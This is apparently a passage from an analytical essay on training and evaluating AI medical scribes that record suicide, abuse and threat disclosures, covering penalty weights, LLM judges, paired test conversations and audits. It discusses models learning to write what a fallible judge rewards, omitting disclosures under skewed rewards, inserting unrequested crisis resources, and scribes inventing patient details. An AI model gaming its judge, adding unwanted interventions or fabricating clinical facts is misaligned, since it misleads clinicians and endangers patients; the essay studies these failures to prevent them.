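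The obvious remedy is to give each kind of error its own penalty. Suppose a developer worries most about inventions, and sets the penalty at 10 for an invented risk and 1 for an omitted one. Correct handling scores 0. A model that is 80% sure that a patient disclosed suicidal thoughts then has a choice between

- stating it, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and
- leaving it out, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

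The model learns to leave the disclosure out whenever its confidence is below 91%. Over 100 such patients, it would miss 80 real disclosures to avoid inventing 20, and the training would have worked as designed. A developer who had read about the Alma complaints but had never heard of a scribe missing a disclosure could easily choose weights like these.

The table shows what the model would learn under other weights. The last column adds an option to ask the professional, with a loss of 0.2 per question, and assumes the answer always settles the matter.

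| Loss for an invented risk | Loss for an omitted risk | Expected loss at 80%: state it | Expected loss at 80%: leave it out | States the risk above | With an option to ask, asks between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 91% | 20% and 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% and 80% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 16 | 33% | 1% and 98% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 16 | 4.8% | 1% and 80% |

If the model can ask, it no longer omits the disclosure at 80%, even with the badly chosen weights in the first row. With those weights, it still omits faint hints, because saying nothing scores best below 20%. The developer would have to raise the penalty for omissions to change that.

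Asking also needs the right price. If a developer gave the model a small bonus for each question, to encourage caution, asking would beat even a correct statement, and the model would ask about everything. Moon cites earlier research in which models trained with an option to abstain ended up always abstaining. Lei and colleagues guard against this in their benchmark by charging for needless refusals. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and a needless refusal loses R, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

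(L − R) / (1 + L).

When the penalty for a wrong answer (L) is 10, a penalty of 2 for needless refusals lowers the confidence the model needs to answer from 91% to 73%. The refusal penalty can also be too high. If it equaled L, the model should never refuse.

#### How the weights can disappear

Dividing scores by their spread, which made earlier attempts to teach thresholds fail, could also cancel the severity weights. If a scribe must either state a risk or leave it out, its drafts of any one training conversation can receive only two different scores, because the conversation either contains the disclosure or doesn't. Without a disclosure, stating the risk scores −10 and leaving it out scores 0; with one, the scores are 0 and −1. Dividing by the spread within each conversation removes the difference between the 10-point and 1-point penalties.

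The model would then learn to state any risk that is more likely than not, regardless of the developer's weights. It would state a risk that was 80% likely, although the weights favored leaving it out. With a penalty of 20 for omissions, it would leave out every risk below 50%, although the weights favored flagging anything above 4.8%. Scoring whole notes with many claims, or adding an option to ask, would preserve some of the difference, while removing the division, as He and colleagues did, would preserve all of it.

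#### Who decides what counts as an error

Scoring a summary also requires identifying which statements are invented and which disclosures are missing. Clinicians could label some conversations, but training needs scores for a great many drafts, so a developer would probably use an LLM judge. The model then learns to write what the judge rewards, even where the judge is wrong.

AI judges are known to be bad at noticing what a note leaves out. If a judge misses half the omissions, a penalty of 20 works like a penalty of 10, and the model's threshold rises from 4.8% to about 9%. If the judge misses nearly all of them, the model learns that omissions carry almost no penalty. A lenient judge might also accept a vague sentence. For example, "Patient discussed some difficult feelings" invents nothing, and a judge might count it as covering a disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

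False denials need their own penalty, because a lenient judge may accept "denies suicidal ideation" as a normal phrase. The scoring program could instead check each denial for supporting words quoted exactly from the source, and apply a large penalty when they are missing.

Accurate quotations are easier to reward because code can check them, so training doesn't need a judge that the model could fool. But the developer would also have to reward quotations for supporting their claims, and checking that requires a judge.

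Quotations could resolve the conflict between the two penalties, which arises because the model must either state a risk or say nothing. If the model can also quote the patient, the developer can train it separately on when to quote a remark and when to state a conclusion. Omitting a relevant remark would carry a heavy penalty, and quoting an irrelevant one a light penalty. For conclusions that the scribe attributes to the patient, the developer could do the reverse, penalizing a wrong conclusion heavily and a missing one lightly. A model that was 80% sure of a conclusion would then quote the remark and leave the conclusion out, and the penalty of 10 for inventions would no longer train it to omit disclosures.

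### Scarce examples

Even well-chosen weights have little effect if few training conversations contain a disclosure. At a base rate of 0.1%, about ten in 10,000 would. With a 20-point penalty for each omission, a model that never mentioned suicide would lose 200 points on those ten, an average of 0.02 points per conversation. Ten examples are also probably too few to include an indirect remark, a child's disclosure and a threat.

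A developer would therefore add more conversations with disclosures, but this changes what the model learns about how common they are. Suppose that in practice one in a thousand conversations contains a disclosure, and a certain ambiguous remark is a disclosure 1% of the time. If half of the training conversations contain disclosures, the same remark will be a disclosure about 91% of the time in training. The model would then confidently flag it in a clinic where it is almost never a disclosure. The developer can correct for this afterwards by adjusting the model's probabilities, but only with a decent estimate of the base rate in each clinic.

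The extra conversations are also hard to obtain, because real disclosures are very private and some companies delete them after sign-off. Actors or language models can produce synthetic transcripts instead.

Synthetic transcripts can resemble real ones and still lack the important parts. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of real and synthetic sessions of prolonged exposure, a therapy in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. The two sets had nearly the same readability scores (88.1 and 89.2) and similar patterns of turn-taking. But they differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress, and those are moments a scribe has to handle well. Synthetic patients may also disclose things more plainly than real ones, in which case a model trained on them could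 learn to catch "I want to kill myself" and miss "I don't see the point of getting up".

Suhas and colleagues also cite their group's work on detecting fabrications in clinical summaries. General-purpose detectors failed to find them, while detectors trained on data with controlled facts also worked on real clinical fabrications. This doesn't show that a scribe trained on artificial examples would do as well, because recognizing a false sentence is easier than writing a note without one. But a good detector could help score a scribe's drafts during training.

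Developers could get more from each transcript by making pairs that differ in a single detail. In one version of the invented appointment, the patient's brother tried to kill himself last year, and in the other, the patient tried to kill herself. A model can't score well on both by reacting to the word "kill", because the correct notes are different. Other pairs could contrast a past threat with a present one, or a session in which the clinician asked about suicide with one in which they didn't. This is only a suggestion, and a model might learn to recognize signs of editing instead of differences in meaning.

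### Transfer to rare claims

The evidence so far suggests that general training in calibration would make risk statements somewhat more reliable, but not reliable enough. When Damani and colleagues tested their calibration-trained model on six datasets unlike its training questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any training. A gap of 21 points is still too large for a threshold of 4.8% to be of much use.

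Applying the threshold outside the model doesn't solve this either. Moon adjusted models' probabilities using one set of quiz questions, then applied a 75% threshold to a second set. The result was worse than adding the line about abstaining, which had made the models decline almost everything. Both sets were short factual questions, and therapy sessions differ from them far more than the two sets differ from each other.

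An average calibration gap, like an average limit on errors, can hide a complete failure on rare claims. A developer could report excellent calibration for an AI scribe whose probabilities for claims about suicidal thoughts were worthless, so risk statements need separate training and measurement.

Models can learn to treat self-harm differently from other topics, because they already do. Suhas and colleagues had four models respond to 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy. All four acknowledged patients' feelings almost perfectly, but in the most severe scenarios, three scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. The models tried to calm patients who were supposed to stay with a painful memory, offered false reassurance, and inserted crisis resources into controlled exercises. The researchers attribute this to safety training. Language models did the scoring,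 so the exact figures may be unreliable.

Those models were acting as therapists, while a scribe only has to write down what happened. But a developer who trains a scribe will usually start from a model with the same tendencies. The scribe might soften a patient's words, or add a safety plan that nobody discussed. A reward that penalized only invented risks would not discourage it from inventing the safety plan, and the next clinician to read the note would think somebody had already dealt with the danger.

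## How the behaviour could be tested

A developer who has trained a scribe to handle risk statements carefully still has to show that it does. Average accuracy is nearly useless for this because it hides rare errors. If a scribe invents a suicide plan in 20 of 10,000 notes of 30 sentences each, removing all 20 plans would raise its sentence-level accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. Spelling drug names slightly better could raise it more.

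Averages close to 100% can also hide large differences. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models that almost never fail on school maths problems. On one type of problem, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 0.025% of the time and the other 0.061%, more than twice as often.

### What a clean result proves

A tester can count invented risk statements separately, but may find none. If a scribe invents one in a fraction p of its notes, the chance of finding none in n independent notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is about 3/n. If no invented risk statement appears in 3,000 notes, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a health service that wrote a million notes a year would add about 1,000 false risk statements to its records annually. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned against reading too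 much into zero events, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

A clean result is also fairly weak evidence that a scribe has improved. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how far a test without failures should shift belief between two possible failure rates. Suppose the old version of a scribe invented a risk in 1 note in 1,000, and the developer claims the new version does so half as often. By this formula, 3,000 clean notes multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 4.5, and multiplying them by 10 would take about 4,600 notes. The formula assumes the notes are roughly independent, so 3,000 drafts of the same 100 conversations would be much weaker evidence.

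The same 3,000 notes provide far less evidence about omissions, because few conversations contain a disclosure. At a base rate of 2%, only 60 would, and a scribe that recorded all 60 disclosures could still miss about 5% in the long run.

### Adding hard cases

The obvious remedy is to fill the test with difficult conversations, and Kaur's calculations support this as long as good and bad scribes behave differently on those conversations. If a bad scribe fails a case 90% of the time and a good one fails it 10% of the time, a single pass is about as much evidence that a scribe is good as 4,400 passes on ordinary cases where the bad scribe fails 1 in 1,000 and the good one fails 1 in 2,000. A case that both scribes fail 90% of the time can't distinguish them.

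But the failure rate on such a test doesn't describe ordinary use. Suppose half of 1,000 test conversations are hard, while only 1% of a clinic's conversations are. The scribe invents a risk in 50 of the 500 hard ones and 1 of the 500 ordinary ones, a raw rate of 5.1%. To estimate the clinic's rate, the tester has to weight each group by its share of real conversations:

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.3%.

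Anyone who quoted the raw figure would overstate the problem about 17 times.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this with real data in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, to find out how many false claims an automatic checker had accepted. A second model re-examined 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed those 11 and 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, as were two of the 89. The error rate was 5% among the claims the doctor saw, but 3.2% after weighting the results to represent all 300.

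A test can't consist only of hard cases. In the invented example, two thirds of the clinic's estimated rate comes from a single error in an ordinary conversation, so one more or one fewer such error would change the estimate a lot. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, which also oversamples inputs likely to cause failures, found that this method saves more effort when failures are more concentrated. If scribes invent risks mainly after long silences in therapy, a test full of long silences will find those errors efficiently, but the tester will still need thousands of ordinary notes if the errors are scattered across all kinds of visit.

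### Conversations that differ in one feature

The best hard cases would be pairs of transcripts that differ in only one feature. In the starting version below, a doctor asks whether the patient has had thoughts of killing herself, and she answers, "Yes, this week."

| Version | What changes | What a correct note records |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure present | Nothing | Suicidal thoughts this week |
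| Disclosure absent | Nobody raises or hints at the subject | Not discussed |
| Denied | "No, never." | Patient denied suicidal thoughts when asked |
| About a relative | "No, but my brother has, this week." | The patient's denial and the brother's thoughts |
| In the past | "Yes, when I was fifteen." | Suicidal thoughts at fifteen |
| Idiomatic | Nobody asks, and she says, "This job is killing me." | Her complaint about work, without a risk statement |
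| Inaudible | A slammed door covers her answer | Clinician asked, answer inaudible |
| Never asked | She says she doesn't see the point of getting up, and the doctor moves on | Her words, and that nobody asked |

The tester would write similar sets for abuse and for threats. For instance, the tester should pair an idiom about killing somebody with a statement in which the speaker means it.

Scribes already make comparable errors about other subjects. Fox and colleagues found that when a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Another attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother and wrote that a patient with inflamed knees had denied any swelling.

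A scribe should pass a pair only if both notes are right. A scribe that always wrote "denies suicidal ideation" would get the denied version right but fail every pair.

Making a clean pair is hard because people repeat themselves. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a similar exercise in which researchers tried to delete one fact at a time from finished notes. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts at complete removal failed a later check. In a conversation, the doctor may say ten minutes after the patient's answer, "Given what you've told me, I'd like to see you tomorrow." If the tester changes the answer to "No, never" but leaves the doctor's sentence in, the scribe has a good reason to suspect a disclosure.

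The tests should also use audio, since a typed transcript leaves out silences and slammed doors. Conversations invented from scratch may be too easy. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios with deliberate traps for scribes and found failures in 18.3% of the resulting notes, compared with 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations. The recordings may have been harder for other reasons, such as inaudible names. Even so, it seems better to have actors re-record a realistic consultation with one answer changed than to write a short scene around a trap.

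About 300 conversations of one version without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for that version at 1%, so testing all eight versions would take about 2,400. Thirty conversations per version could only rule out failure rates above about 10%, but that's enough to detect a scribe that habitually fills in denials. The tester should play the recordings directly to the product instead of accepting notes from the company, as Ontario's procurement agency did, and should keep the recordings secret so that nobody can train on them.

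### Five separate scores

| Score | What the tester counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Notes stating a risk that nobody disclosed | Conversations without that disclosure |
| Omission | Notes leaving out a disclosure | Conversations with a disclosure |
| False denial | Notes recording a denial that nobody made | Conversations without a denial |
| Valid quotation | Risk statements whose quoted words match the recording and support the whole claim | All risk statements in the notes |
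| Appropriate marking | Inferred, inaudible or undiscussed points that the note marks correctly | All points that need a mark |

A scribe could get a perfect score for avoiding fabrication by never mentioning risk, or for marking uncertainty by attaching "possible" to everything. The test therefore also needs to measure how often the scribe marks a plain statement as doubtful.

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) is a good precedent for keeping such scores separate. It had four models read 200 handwritten Indian prescriptions three times each, and sorted the details they invented into three tiers by severity: medicines (including wrong guesses at a drug's active ingredient), other clinical details, and administrative details such as the prescriber's name. GPT-5.6 invented fewer details in total than Gemini 3.1 Pro (1,771 against 1,837) but more in the medicine tier (600 against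 530), so a buyer who saw only the totals would have picked the model with more of the dangerous errors.

The benchmark also distinguishes blank fields from fields that are hard to read. It counts filling a blank field as a fabrication and skipping a field a human could read as an omission. Muse Spark 1.2 had the fewest fabrications in every tier but skipped readable fields most often. Claude Opus 5 rarely skipped a clear field, but it filled 2,316 fields that were blank on the prescriptions, compared with 833 for GPT-5.6. For a scribe, the equivalent of a blank field is a "suicide risk" heading when nobody raised the subject during the visit.

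Somil and colleagues withhold a model's score for hard-to-read fields when it has fewer than five of them. They are right to set a minimum, but five disclosures would be far too few to test a scribe.

### A ranking that depends on the cost ratio

A service choosing between products has to weigh the scores against each other. Suppose two summarizers each write 10,000 notes in a clinic where 1% of conversations contain a disclosure. Summarizer A states a risk only on strong evidence and usually leaves a heading blank when nobody discussed that topic. Summarizer B states risks readily and fills in every heading.

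| Errors in 10,000 notes | Summarizer A | Summarizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented risks | 10 | 100 |
| Omitted disclosures | 20 | 5 |
| False denials | 10 | 100 |

Let the penalty be 1 for an invented risk and R for an omission. As before, a false denial counts the same as an omission for the one patient in ten who is at risk, so its average penalty is R/10. A's total penalty is then 10 + 21R and B's is 100 + 15R.

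| Cost of an omission (R) | Total for A | Total for B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | 175 | A |
| 10 | 220 | 250 | A |
| 15 | 325 | 325 | Equal |
| 20 | 430 | 400 | B |
| 50 | 1,060 | 850 | B |

Both products are the same in every row, so a company could pick the ratio that favours its own scribe. A test should therefore publish the separate counts along with totals for several ratios.

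The choice of scores matters as much as the ratio. If the tester had not counted false denials, B would win at a ratio of 10, with a total of 150 against 210. B would also win at any ratio above 3 if it had marked 90 of its 100 invented risks as questions for the clinician, with a penalty of 0.2 each. In a clinic where both disclosures and patients at risk are a tenth as common, the original two products would be equal at a ratio of 150 instead of 15.

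Chance can also reverse the ranking. B missed 5 of 100 disclosures, which is compatible with a long-run rate of about 10%. At that rate, B's total for a ratio of 20 would be 500, and A would rank first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating a rare failure can leave a danger unnoticed, while overestimating it creates false alarms or misdirects auditing effort. It proposes a scoring method that can penalize the two mistakes differently. A simpler precaution is to recalculate the totals with each error rate at its upper bound and treat the products as tied if the ranking changes.

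### How strict the reviewer is

All these counts depend on someone deciding that a note is wrong, and the audit by Fox and colleagues shows how much that decision matters. The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, but they didn't use its products in the audit.

The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of these, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Claude Opus 5 searched the resulting 565 notes in twelve separate passes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute all 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Many findings describe the same mistake, so they amount to roughly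 265 distinct errors.

The failures most relevant to risk statements are those where the scribe invented a detail that the conversation left unknown. A scribe that did this under a suicide risk heading would record a denial the patient never made. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note called them "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. A man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and pain that "started yesterday" was given a calendar date. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would often supply the name, sex and date in a real clinic. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often a scribe left an unknown detail blank or marked it as unknown, so their audit shows that scribes invent details but not how strong the tendency is.

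The researchers then repeated the review on 1,295 of the candidate errors from 115 notes, using the same model and evidence but a different instruction. The original instruction was to refute a candidate if refuting it was at all defensible, or if the model was uncertain. The new one was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The share of candidates verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

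Neither result is the true error rate. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, which suggests that few of the 618 are false alarms. But between them, the two clinicians saw 13 candidates that the models had refuted, and accepted all 13 as real errors. Either clinicians' ordinary standard is closer to the lenient instruction, or they tend to agree with any finding a checker shows them.

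The strict instruction would be a poor one for risk statements. It told the models to excuse justified clinical inference, which some evaluators would count as fabrication, and normal documentation conventions, which could include "denies suicidal ideation". The strict review upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions and 4.5% of suspected cases where a scribe recorded a plan or possibility as done or definite. If a scribe wrote "suicidal thoughts" where the clinician had said "possibly", the review might well dismiss the error.

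A tester also has to decide where in the note a disclosure must appear. Fox and colleagues had a model examine 40 of the rejected omissions, and it found that the reviewers had dismissed 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This is reasonable for a blood pressure reading, but much less so for a patient's suicidal thoughts that appear under "social history" while the risk section is blank.

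The tester should write down what counts as an error in each version of the conversation before seeing any notes, and publish those rules with the results. Buyers need the rules to compare products. Fox and colleagues note that NHS England requires organisations to obtain a supplier's error rates but sets no standard for measuring them.

### Automatic checkers

Checking thousands of notes by hand is slow, so most testers will want an LLM judge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had one correct note and one with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

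The researchers tried eight judge designs and measured how often each gave the faulty note a lower score than its correct version, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. They did no better when given a single note to assess, as in real use. The two designs that caught the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that had one, but also 32% of the correct notes. This is probably because an omission, unlike an invented sentence, leaves nothing on the page for the judge to examine.

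Closed questions help detect omissions. Researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note, rather than asking whether anything was missing. On one set of pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts raised this to 0.634, and a system that judged each fact separately scored 0.786.

Flagging a note if any critical fact was absent worked better than averaging the verdicts on all the listed facts. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% for the average. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average, so correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

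Even the improved methods miss most omissions. On the full set, the rule about critical facts caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct ones. A single long prompt that told the model to list and check the facts caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. When another version of the missing statement appeared elsewhere in the note, the rule caught none of the 57 cases and the prompt caught 4. The settings also didn't carry over to notes from real scribes, where the false alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the rule and 44.2% for the prompt.

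Paired conversations avoid much of this difficulty because the tester already knows which fact matters. The judge only has to answer questions such as "Does the note record that the patient had suicidal thoughts this week?" and "Does the note record that she denied them?", without having to find the disclosure in the transcript. Comparing the scribe's note with a clinician's note would be much less reliable. The researchers checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public datasets against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

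People still need to check the judge's verdicts, as the cardiology study shows. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. They then examined all 606 of the checker's flags by hand:

| What the flag turned out to be | Flags |
|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 |
| A mistake by the checker | 235 |
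| A claim that another source supported | 50 |
| A claim from a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the hallucinations the checker flagged were real. It also missed many real ones. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations the researchers eventually confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

The system rewrote any claim that the checker rejected, and this rewriting caused 17 of the 49 real errors left in the final answers. A test of risk statements might produce fewer false flags, because the checker was a small model and judging a claim against dense guidelines is harder than answering one closed question about a note. Even so, the errors caused by rewriting are another reason for a checker to send doubtful risk statements to a person instead of changing the text.

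### Testing after deployment

A good laboratory result applies only to the product as it was on the day of the test. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number from any of their three scribes, and companies update these products continuously. A service could play a small set of recordings to its scribe every day. With 50 recordings a day, on the first day of a fault the service would almost certainly notice it if it affected one in ten of those notes, and would have about a 40% chance of noticing it if it affected one in a hundred. The fault in Alma's tool seems to have lasted only days, so a yearly test would probably have missed it.

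Complaints from clinicians are useful but can't be used to calculate an error rate. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at a large American hospital system had typed into their AI scribe. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used it for 50,123 visits and left comments on 467, or 0.93%. Only 55 doctors left any, and one of them wrote about a third of the total. Some comments described mistakes that would be dangerous in a risk statement, such as confusing a patient's history with a caregiver's, or fabricating history. But Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct a draft without reporting the error, so a draft with no comment may still have contained mistakes.

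The service can find some corrections to risk statements by comparing drafts with signed notes. The summarizer may have invented a statement that the clinician deleted, or omitted one that the clinician added. This comparison doesn't require a recording, but it misses errors that clinicians overlook.

To find omitted disclosures, an auditor has to compare signed notes with what people said. Suppose a service has 10,000 notes, of which 200 contain a risk statement. The auditor could check all 200 and a random 300 of the rest. If one of those 300 omitted a disclosure, the best estimate would be about 33 omissions among the 9,800 notes without a risk statement, but the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 180. Even a careful audit of this size could rule out only a very large problem.

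Such audits are difficult because many services will already have deleted the recordings to protect patients' privacy. Services could keep a random sample for a few weeks with patients' consent, but people who have disclosed abuse may be the least willing to let a stranger listen, in which case the sample would miss the conversations most important to the audit.

Automatic checking exposes the conversation to more companies. Fox and colleagues warn that using their method on real consultations would send every complete transcript and note to two model providers, so a service would first need data protection agreements and approval. Removing names helps, but the service should replace each name consistently in the transcript and the note, because blanking names out would prevent the checker from detecting any that the scribe had invented.

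The people described in a note can find errors that nobody else would. Rebecca Green discovered the claim about mushrooms only because she read her urologist's letter. Patients also know whether anyone asked them about suicide, so a service could put that question to a random sample of them soon after their visits and compare their answers with the notes. This would test for false denials without keeping recordings. Some patients would misremember, so the service should treat a mismatch as a reason to ask the clinician, not as proof of an error.

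Reports of this kind will still be very uneven. A patient who reads her notes may notice an invented overdose but overlook a missing disclosure, or be relieved that it isn't there. Young children can't check the notes about them. A father may never see a note that wrongly records him threatening his son. If he did make the threat, showing him the note could put the boy in danger, and he may dispute it anyway. A service therefore needs to let people challenge a statement without the challenge automatically deleting it, and it has to keep the relevant seconds of audio long enough for them to do so.
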